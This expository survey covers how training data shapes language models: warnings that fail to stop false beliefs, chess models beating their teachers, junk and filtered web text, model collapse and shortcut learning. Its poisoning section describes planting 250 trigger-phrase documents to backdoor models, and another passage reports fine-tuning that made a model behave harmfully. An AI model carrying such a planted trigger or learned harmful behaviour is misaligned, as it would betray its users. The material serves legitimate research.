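The researchers made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, a model generated many documents that presented it as true. The researchers then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document, stating that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, on the documents for each claim and tested it with 50 questions of four types.

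| Training or prompt | Average rate of belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 15.3% |

The warnings barely changed what the model learned in training, though the same model mostly understood them when it read the documents in a prompt. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much either. The effect also appeared in a smaller Qwen model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Labels that called the claim fictional, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, also failed. With these labels, the smaller Qwen model's belief in the claim rose from 12.0% to more than 97%.

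Two changes to the documents did reduce belief in the false claims. When the documents also stated what had really happened, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, average belief fell to 39.9%. When the sentences themselves denied the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

The 7% came from a claim that an invented man called Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied this when asked directly, but tended to fill in "dentist" when given a sentence with a gap. It had apparently learned to associate his name with the word from the many documents saying that he is not a dentist. Excluding words related to dentistry from the training loss lowered the rate to 1.6%.

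The training objective partly explains these results. A document with a warning at the top still contains sentences in which Sheeran wins the race, and the model has to predict their words. It can learn either that he wins in documents of this kind or that he actually won. Both lead to good predictions on the training documents, but only the second makes the model repeat the claim elsewhere. Training on a sentence denying that he won instead teaches the model to predict the denial.

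Mayne and colleagues tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained the smaller Qwen model on documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions about the claim, with answers that didn't endorse it. The model learned to predict the documents without believing the claim, and its loss on new documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12. A model trained without the questions reached the same loss but did believe the claim. The loss therefore didn't favour either belief, just as the test loss couldn't distinguish the three transformers that Reizinger and colleagues trained on strings of a's and b's.

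When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief in the claim rose quickly. They conclude that the models have an inductive bias towards treating such claims as true, though they don't know where the bias comes from.

The effect can extend to behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaves harmfully, each with a warning not to respond this way. It became about as harmful as a copy trained without the warnings. They didn't find this in every model they tried.

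These experiments all used fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to pretraining on web text. Language models generally identify Harry Potter as fictional, although his books describe magic as real. This may be because the web also contains many sentences that call him a character in a novel, which work more like direct denials than like warnings at the top of a page. The researchers mention an unpublished test that supports this explanation. When half the documents asserted a claim and the other half denied it in the sentence itself, belief in the more absurd claims stayed near zero.

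## Chess models trained on weak players' games

Weak chess players make both kinds of mistake from the previous section, one-off blunders and bad habits that thousands of players share. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers on weak players' games, and two of the models played better than anyone in their training data. This effect, which the researchers call transcendence, depends on how a program picks moves from the model's predictions and on which kind of mistake the players make.

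### Three rating caps

The games came from Lichess, a free online chess site where the average player is rated about 1500. Zhang and colleagues took the public games from January to October 2023, about a billion of them. They made three training sets by leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a 50-million-parameter transformer on each. The models, called ChessFormers, learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The record includes the moves and the final result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

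To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. They had already rated these levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against other bots on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. This rule is harsh for a model that always plays its top choice, since all five attempts would be nearly the same.

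Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.001 to 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely move, and at 0.001 the program plays it almost every time.

| Highest rating in the training data | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Better than every player in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 | yes |
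| 1300 | about 1500 | yes |
| 1500 | similar to the players in the data | no |

The first two models exceeded the rating caps on their training data only at low sampling temperatures. In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) write that they got the idea from an older chess program, Maia 1. It is a convolutional network trained to imitate players rated 1100 to 1200, but it consistently plays at about 1500. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the transformer architecture.

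### From an average to a majority vote

Suppose $k$ players produced the training data and each contributed equally to every position. Write $f_i(y\mid x)$ for the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$. The model with the lowest possible loss predicts the average of the players:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

If a program samples moves from this average, the expected quality of its moves is the average of the players' expected quality. An average can't exceed the best player, so a perfect imitator at temperature 1 never beats its best teacher. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ changes the probabilities to

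$$p_\tau(y\mid x)=\frac{\bar f(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\bar f(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches one. The formula in the paper is slightly different but has the same limit. The most likely move is the one the players choose most often, so the program in effect chooses each move by a vote among them.

If ten players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of four worse moves at random, each worse move is played 10% of the time. If the players instead share a bad habit, one of the worse moves might be played 60% of the time and the best move only 10%.

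| Temperature | Best move played, scattered errors | Best move played, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The vote removes the scattered errors and makes the shared mistake permanent. Krestnikov's maths models had the same trouble with a consistent false rule.

The ten players with scattered errors are identical, so the vote would work just as well with only one of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a single player who sometimes chooses moves at random and otherwise plays perfectly. A model trained on this player's games will beat the player at a low enough temperature, because it drops the random moves.

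With several players, the vote can be right even if every player's favourite move is wrong. If one player chooses a bad move 60% of the time and the best move 40%, and another does the same with a different bad move, then on average each bad move gets 30% and the best move gets 40%. Zhang and colleagues prove a more extreme version, in which each player is perfect in one group of positions and plays at random everywhere else. With ten such players and 30 legal moves, one of them best, the best move gets 13% and each of the others 3%. The vote therefore picks the best move, and it outperforms every individual player if the test includes positions from at least two groups.

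The paper's general theorem says that a model outperforms its best teacher at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if choosing the most likely moves under the teachers' average would do so. This is close to a restatement, but it shows that the result depends on whether the most popular moves are good. The theory assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit and test positions that the training data cover.

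### Where the extra strength comes from

Zhang and colleagues checked whether low temperatures improve play a little in every position or a lot in a few. They used 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against their weakest Stockfish level. For each position, they used Stockfish to compare the moves the model would make at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
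|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from a few critical positions. Even at this temperature, the model found Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time. So the model probably gained more from avoiding blunders than from finding the best moves, which can be enough to beat players who blunder several times a game.

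They also tested several language models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and got better answers at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text.

### Is diversity what the third model lacked?

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed because its training data were less diverse. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The 1500-rated players' remaining weaknesses may be gaps in knowledge that most of them share.

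To test this, they took a million games from each training set and found the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per set. For each position they calculated the entropy of the players' moves, divided by its largest possible value:

$$\frac{-\sum_y \bar f(y\mid x)\log_2 \bar f(y\mid x)}{\log_2(\text{number of legal moves})}$$

The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average was highest for the set capped at 1000 and lowest for the set capped at 1500, as predicted.

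This is weak evidence, because entropy doesn't depend on which move is good. In the example of the ten players, if the five moves are the only legal ones, the value is 0.76 for both the scattered errors and the shared mistake, even though the vote is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

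With only three training sets, diversity is also hard to separate from everything else that changes with the rating cap. Perhaps a model of this size that plays without being given the board position can't get much past 1500, whatever games it is trained on. The two successful models both reached about that level, although their caps were 300 points apart. Training a larger model on the games capped at 1500 would help settle this, and so would comparing training sets with the same ratings but different patterns of error.

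Zhang and colleagues varied diversity directly in a simulation. Five artificial experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using its own distorted copy of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But larger distortions also make each expert worse, which leaves more room for improvement, so the simulation has the same weakness as the chess experiment.

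Language models that discuss a question before answering provide better evidence that shared errors limit a group. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that groups of small models showed better judgement after discussion than when their separate answers were combined, provided the models came from different families. Copies of one model differ only through random sampling, so they presumably share most of their misconceptions.

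### Positions that no player reached

The vote is easiest to picture in the opening, where thousands of people have faced the same position. After about move 15, a typical position has never occurred before, so the model has no recorded moves to count and must estimate what players would do from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it can do this because it compresses games into a shared representation. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the model's activations, in which positions with similar chances of winning tend to lie close together. The plot is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the edits that showed how Othello-GPT uses its board.

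The theorems assume that the training data cover the test positions, so it matters how far this generalisation extends. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess models by trying to provoke them into illegal moves. Models trained on a large set of Lichess games seemed surprisingly reliable when tests started from openings in the training data. The attacks succeeded much more often when tests started from random legal openings of 10, 20 or 30 moves per player, and the models did worse the further the position was from ordinary play.

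The paper's explanation is that these models learn to predict good moves as well as legal ones. They therefore give high probability to only a few moves and tend to return the game to familiar positions. For the same reason, a ChessFormer at low temperature might look stronger than it is, though it did have to respond to whatever Stockfish played.

### Three ways to outperform the experts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory beyond the vote in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish "skill denoising" (averaging out errors), "skill selection" (relying on whoever knows the subject) and "skill generalization" (combining facts that no single expert knows all of).

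They tested all three on a network of invented facts, such as who holds which job in which country. Simulated experts, who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, wrote short paragraphs about what they believed. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on these paragraphs and tested them on completing the true facts.

In the denoising experiment, when 100 experts each got a random 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. As with Krestnikov's random errors, the correct answer is the most common one because the wrong answers are scattered. Unlike the chess player with random lapses, each expert repeats the same false beliefs, so the model needs more experts rather than more text from one of them.

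Selection can favor the truth even when most people share a misconception. Suppose nine people believe something false and a tenth knows the truth. If they all write about the subject equally often, false statements outnumber true ones nine to one. If the tenth is a specialist who writes about it ten times as often as each of the others, true statements outnumber false ones ten to nine.

This can also work without a low temperature. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, or 70% overall. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer 80% of the text about cryptography, a model that just samples from the mixture is right 82% of the time. The earlier proof that an imitator can't do this assumed that everyone contributes equally to every topic. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues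 show that such a model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's average score on question $x$ and $g$ is the expert's share of the text about it. On average, then, the better expert on a question has to write more about it. This condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success.

The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields. An expert who is right about a share $s$ of a field writes down each fact in it with probability $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$. When $\alpha$ is 1, an expert who is right about 5% of a field writes down 5% of its facts, and when $\alpha$ is 0.8, that rises to 24%. With enough experts, the models became almost perfect even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, and accuracy rose with $\alpha$. The researchers tried only values of $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1. Even at 0.8,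 an expert is five times as likely to write down a fact from a fully known field as one from a completely unknown field, and people on the internet may be less selective than that.

Chess offers some evidence for selection as well. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) combined five small models, each fine-tuned on a different grandmaster's games, with a router that chooses between them. The combination played better than versions with the same size, routing and training budget whose component models were trained on randomly shuffled games, so keeping each player's games separate helped. The models are still much weaker than the grandmasters. The best single model scored only 65.6% against Stockfish's lowest level.

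Neither voting nor selection can produce an answer that no expert would give. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their own result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Abreu and colleagues' third experiment comes closer to providing such evidence. They asked questions that require combining facts from two experts, such as where someone's employer is based, when one expert knows who the employer is and another knows where it is based. They trained a model with a billion parameters on the individual facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that one expert could supply alone.

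The model learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the questions that combined facts from different experts. Shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type reached 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and varying the wording of the single facts raised it to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. But Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the employer first splits the question into two, each about a fact that some expert already knew.

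## Pretraining on junk, filtered and model-written text

Unlike the chess games and invented facts in the previous section, most web text has little to do with anything a developer wants to test, and some of it is spam, nonsense or the output of other models. Developers usually filter it by "quality", but that word can refer to whether a text is correct, relevant to what people will ask, different from the rest of the data, or repeated many times. A list of serial numbers may be correct but useless, and a page of insults may add variety. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether low-quality text harms a model, largely because they change different properties.

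### Facts diluted with junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on invented biographies with details such as date of birth, university and employer. One eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of people the models were later tested on. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, too many for any of them to come up often. These biographies were as correct and well written as the useful ones, and were junk only because their facts rarely recurred and weren't tested.

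The table compares how much the models stored about the tested people. An exposure is one appearance of a person's facts in training, usually in new wording.

| Other seven eighths of the tokens | Exposures of each useful fact | Storage compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | up to 20 times less |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
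| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | the same |
| 100 million people, useful texts labelled | 100 | 2 times less |
| 100 million people, useful texts labelled | 300 | the same |

The recovery with longer training is less complete than it looks, because every row is compared with the same baseline. Without junk, going from 100 to 1,000 exposures raised storage from about 1 bit per parameter to 2. With junk, 1,000 exposures gave only about 0.8 bits, and the training run was eight times as long. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that longer training barely helped models with up to 6.9 billion parameters when biographies made up only a small share of the training text.

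The repetitive junk did no harm, probably because a model soon learns 1,000 biographies and then has little left to learn from them. Repetition wastes computing time here, but it doesn't take up storage that the useful facts need.

### Why a source label helps

The label was a special token at the start of every useful biography. It contained no facts about the person and only marked the biography as worth storing. Without it, a model could tell useful biographies from junk only by the name, and only if it had already learned that name. Training on each junk biography also adjusts the weights towards facts that will probably never come up again, which can disturb the useful ones. With the label, a model can learn to recall stored facts when the token is present and to rely on general frequencies when it isn't. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't examine the weights to confirm this explanation, but they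 point out that nobody told the model what the token meant.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Mayne and colleagues that warnings at the top of a document barely stopped a model from learning false claims. But the token only had to mark text worth remembering, whereas the warnings had to stop the model from applying what it learned from the document in other contexts.

Web addresses work as labels on real text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each page's address placed before its text needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. In the same study, topic or quality labels brought no noticeable speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores could also help if they were fine-grained enough.

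Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars, where the experimenters knew the hidden type of every document. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the type from a short, unlabelled beginning, presumably because the label had usually made this inference unnecessary. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes one way to prepare models for unlabelled prompts, which is to leave out the labels for the last 10% of training.

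### Filtered and unfiltered web text

Filtering removes the junk instead of labelling the rest. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filters improved models significantly even though they removed more than 10% of the data. More recent comparisons also found that filtering helps when web text is plentiful and the number of training tokens is fixed. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens each, and those trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks than those trained on a random sample. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) continued training Llama-2-7B on Romanian web text and found that filtering helped with the number of tokens matched.

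In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested data filtering when text is limited but computing power isn't. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest removed pages without common English words and kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, also removed duplicates and pages that a classifier scored as poor, and kept 2.1%. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for as long as further training helped.

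The comparison used average loss on three collections of cleaner text. For the smallest model, most of the filtered versions gave lower loss than the full, unfiltered sample throughout. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the full sample eventually predicted the cleaner text better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. Results on three sets of easy questions followed roughly the same trends but were much noisier.

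The filtered versions contained less text, so models trained on them repeated it more often. By the time a model has gone through the full sample once, a model trained on the DCLM-Baseline version has gone through its text about 48 times. To test whether this mattered, Mohri and colleagues gave the second model 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, about seven times as many as the filter had left, but the model trained on the full sample still did better. The experiment shows that a large model gains more from new mediocre text than from repeated good text, which doesn't contradict the studies in which good text was plentiful.

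The advantage of unfiltered data also takes longer to appear in larger samples. For a billion-parameter model, the full sample overtook one of the filtered versions after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a model trained on a full 240-trillion-token crawl would need about $10^{30}$ operations to benefit from leaving it unfiltered, roughly 2,000 times the computation they give for current frontier models. This estimate extends the trend to a crawl 24,000 times larger than their largest sample, so it is very uncertain. Even if it is right, filtering remains sensible for now.

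### Scrambled pages and wrong answers

Mohri and colleagues also added worse text on purpose. In one experiment, they shuffled the words within each of a set of extra web pages. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with these pages, but one with 330 million eventually did better, even when there were several times as many shuffled pages as normal ones. The shuffled pages were new to the model and still contained some information, such as that "France" and "Paris" appear together. Documents made of random letter strings contain almost no information, and large models mostly learned to handle those too.

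A large model can apparently recognise shuffled pages and treat them separately. This fits the finding that shuffled pages lowered the average loss on normal text but didn't help with the first token of a document, when the model can't yet tell whether the page is shuffled. A label would provide that information from the start. The need to recognise junk also helps explain why the junk biographies did so much damage, since they looked exactly like the useful ones. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can get better at predicting ordinary text while storing fewer rare facts.

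Incorrect text is a different problem. Mohri and colleagues analyse it by assuming that a large model predicts an answer by a weighted vote among similar training examples. Write $p$ for the correct answer's share of the vote, $t$ for the share of correct examples a filter keeps and $f$ for the share of incorrect ones it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss by

$$-\log_2\left(p+(1-p)\frac{f}{t}\right)\text{ bits.}$$

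Suppose a filter keeps half the correct examples and a tenth of the incorrect ones, so $f/t$ is 0.2. The filter saves 0.74 bits if half the examples were correct before filtering, but only 0.06 bits if 95% were. A filter that keeps incorrect examples more often than correct ones makes things worse, even if the remaining text is polished.

One estimate of how much of the web is wrong used a language model to judge pages related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. These are academic subjects with distinctive keywords, so the ratio could be much lower for popular misconceptions.

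### Offensive text that made a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested text that is low in quality because it is offensive. They trained Olmo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. In other runs they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They then tried to make each model less toxic by steering, which shifts activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

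| Training text and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The forum posts made the unsteered model more toxic, but they also made the toxicity easier to remove with steering. Steering raises the loss, so models should be compared at a similar loss. In that comparison, the model trained with 4chan posts is clearly better on ToxiGen. On the other prompts, it is slightly better with gentle steering and slightly worse with stronger steering. The benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

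Li and colleagues attribute this to the superposition described for the taxi model. A concept that is rare in the training data shares its direction with unrelated concepts, so steering against it disturbs those too. More examples give the concept a direction of its own. In support, linear probes detected toxicity slightly better in the model trained with 4chan posts. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* had already found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it.

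The design keeps the clean text constant, which rules out a loss of good data as a cause of any harm. But the models trained on 4chan posts also saw more text in total, and Li and colleagues did not compare them with models trained on an equal amount of other forum text. The small gain in general knowledge they report could therefore come from the extra tokens. The gain in steering is harder to explain that way, because it concerns what the posts contain.

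### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found harm from much less text. They further trained four finished chat models on posts from Twitter, now X. The junk posts had under 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, shares and replies, while the control posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content, counting clickbait, exaggerated claims and superficial topics as junk. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, and every model then received the same short training in following instructions. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on science questions and on finding information in long texts.

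| Share of junk | Science, junk by popularity and length | Science, junk by content | Long texts, junk by popularity and length | Long texts, junk by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |

With the same instruction training but no posts, the model scored 77.2 and 93.9. Training on 20% junk did almost no harm, and even 80% did little when the junk was defined by content. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the web-filtering experiments, which trained large models from the start on junk mixed with better text. Xing and colleagues, by contrast, trained finished models on only short posts just before the test.

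The design matched the total amount of text but not the length of individual texts, which matters because a model can copy brevity. When Xing and colleagues tested the two selection criteria separately, selecting by length alone lowered the science score by 10.0 points relative to the control, and selecting by popularity alone lowered it by 16.6. Popularity can hardly affect a model directly, so it must correlate with something in the wording that the study doesn't identify.

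When the models got science questions wrong, they had usually answered without reasoning first. They may have picked up a habit of brevity, a spurious regularity of the posts, rather than lost the ability to reason. Xing and colleagues think the damage goes beyond habit, since ten times as much instruction training still left the science score 17.3 points below that of the model that saw no posts. The effect also varied a lot between models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the junk lowered the science score by only 4.5 points, to 83.5. The reported "psychopathy" score on a personality test rose from 39.7 to 75.7 in Llama, but only from 0.3 to 1.1 in Qwen2.5 7B.

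### Training on a model's own output

Model-written text is often fluent and correct, so the worry is about its diversity. Shumailov and colleagues called the problem model collapse in 2024. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the early work, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lost rare cases and variety.

Sampling causes the loss of rare cases. Suppose a model has learned the exact frequencies in 1,000 sentences, one of which describes a rare disease. If the model writes 1,000 new sentences, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. A second model trained only on those sentences then can't mention it, and neither can any later model in the chain. The chance that the disease has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and about 84% after ten. Sampling at a low temperature, which made the chess models stronger, would speed up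 the loss because it makes unlikely outputs even rarer.

The standard reply, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues made in 2024, is that people don't delete the old web when models write new pages. If the original sentences stay in the training data, the disease can become a smaller share of the text but can't vanish from it. The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate for a model that learns a single average from $n$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$. In each later round, the model generates $n$ new measurements around its current estimate. They either replace the old data or join them. After $k$ rounds, the variance of the error is

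$$\text{replacing: }\;k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{accumulating: }\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right).$$

The error grows without limit if each new batch replaces the earlier data, but it never exceeds 1.65 times its starting value if the batches accumulate, because each new batch is then a smaller part of the total.

Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some studies in which the error levels off and others in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. In the example, ten rounds of accumulation give an error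 of 1.55 times the starting value, while ten batches of real measurements would have reduced it to 0.1 times that value. Accumulation therefore prevents the runaway decline, but the model learns nothing from the added text.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* lists the accuracy of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the dataset as factors in stability, and notes that even accumulation needs further mathematical assumptions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable only when training uses no real data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a more realistic case than either extreme by adding new human text in every round while the synthetic share rises, and counts the rounds until performance falls below a threshold. For language models, average scores may hide the damage because fluency and factual accuracy can diverge, a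 pattern described in *SynthSentry* (2026).

Much of the synthetic text developers use doesn't come from such a loop. Nemotron-CC, a web dataset described in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are model-written paraphrases. A paraphrase can keep the rare facts in its source, whereas freely generated text has to get them from the model. The web sample Mohri and colleagues used dates from before 2023 and probably contains little model-written text, so their case against filtering may not apply to newer pages.

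### A few hundred planted documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the share of bad text hardly matters, unlike in the cases so far. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and included a small number of documents that consistently paired a particular trigger phrase with gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when there were 250 of these documents, but not when there were 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

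Larger models here also train on more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed number of planted documents makes up a smaller share of their training data. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of text by training their two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, and the outcome still depended on the number of planted documents. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning and when the planted documents taught a different response, switching from English to German.

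This is surprising given the results on diluted biographies and the finding by Wei and colleagues that how well a model memorises an inserted passage depends on the passage's frequency relative to the dataset. The most likely explanation is that the planted documents all teach one simple rule and nothing contradicts it. In the weighted vote described above, clean pages carry almost no weight in predicting what follows a phrase they never contain, so adding more of them changes little. A model must store each biography separately, however, and biographies compete with other facts for storage. The result doesn't mean that 250 documents could change what a model has learned about a well-known fact, because a false statement about the capital of France, for example, would compete with a great many true ones. In the experiments with German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the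 planted response, though at different rates in different runs.

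## Sentence patterns that models use in place of meaning

Souly and colleagues deliberately linked a surface feature, the trigger phrase, to a response. Ordinary training data contain many such links by accident. A model that learns one can answer correctly without using the meaning of the sentence.

### What a cue is worth

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a surface feature, or cue, points to the right one in 95% of the training items. The table gives the accuracy of three models on three tests. All three models answer correctly whenever the cue points to the right answer.

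| | Cue right 95% of the time, as in training | Cue right 50% of the time | Cue right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cue | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Gets half the misleading items right | 97.5% | 75% | 52.5% |
| Uses the real rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best and worst models score 5 points apart on a test drawn from the same source as the training data, but 95 points apart when the link is reversed.

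The training loss also does little to separate a model that relies on the cue from one that has learned the real rule. Guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per item, and giving the cue's answer a probability of 95% lowers it to 0.29 bits. Learning the real rule can remove only that last 0.29 bits. If the link between the cue and the answer is reversed, the loss of the model that relies on the cue rises to 4.1 bits, about four times the loss from guessing.

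### Word overlap and entailment

The best-known test of this kind is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied natural language inference. In this task, a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 labelled pairs.

When the second sentence in a pair was an unbroken run of words from the first, the right label was usually "entailment" (1,274 of 1,346 pairs, or 95%). A looser cue for entailment is that all the words of the second sentence appear somewhere in the first. Only 261 pairs contradicted this cue, about one in 1,500 of the whole training set, so a model could get all of them wrong and barely lose any accuracy.

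McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around these two cues and a third, which is that the second sentence is a complete clause or phrase within the first. For each cue they wrote ten sentence patterns, five where the cue gives the right answer and five where it misleads, and generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" but doesn't entail them. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly, so a model couldn't answer correctly from common sense alone.

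"Right for the Wrong Reasons" reports tests of four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, Google's leading language model at the time. On HANS, BERT scored 95% to 99% where the cues were right and 4% to 16% where they misled. It always treated "The doctor saw the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer saw the doctor", although other tests had shown that it can tell subjects from objects. BERT probably had the information but had not learned to use it for this task. People recruited online also found HANS hard, but they scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, so the cues don't seem to have caused their errors.

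Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data raised BERT's score to 100%. Some of this improvement carried over to sentence types left out of the extra data, but leaving types out could also create a new cue. In one run, the extra data contained passive sentences only where the answer was "no entailment". BERT then got every passive sentence whose answer was "entailment" wrong, though it had previously got that type right.

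*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that models with similar scores on the MNLI test can differ widely on HANS.

### Later models on HANS

Larger models did better on HANS, though not reliably. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 52%, close to chance, without examples in the prompt and 73% with several. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested chat models on the HANS pairs where each cue misleads. The figures for BERT come from McCoy and colleagues.

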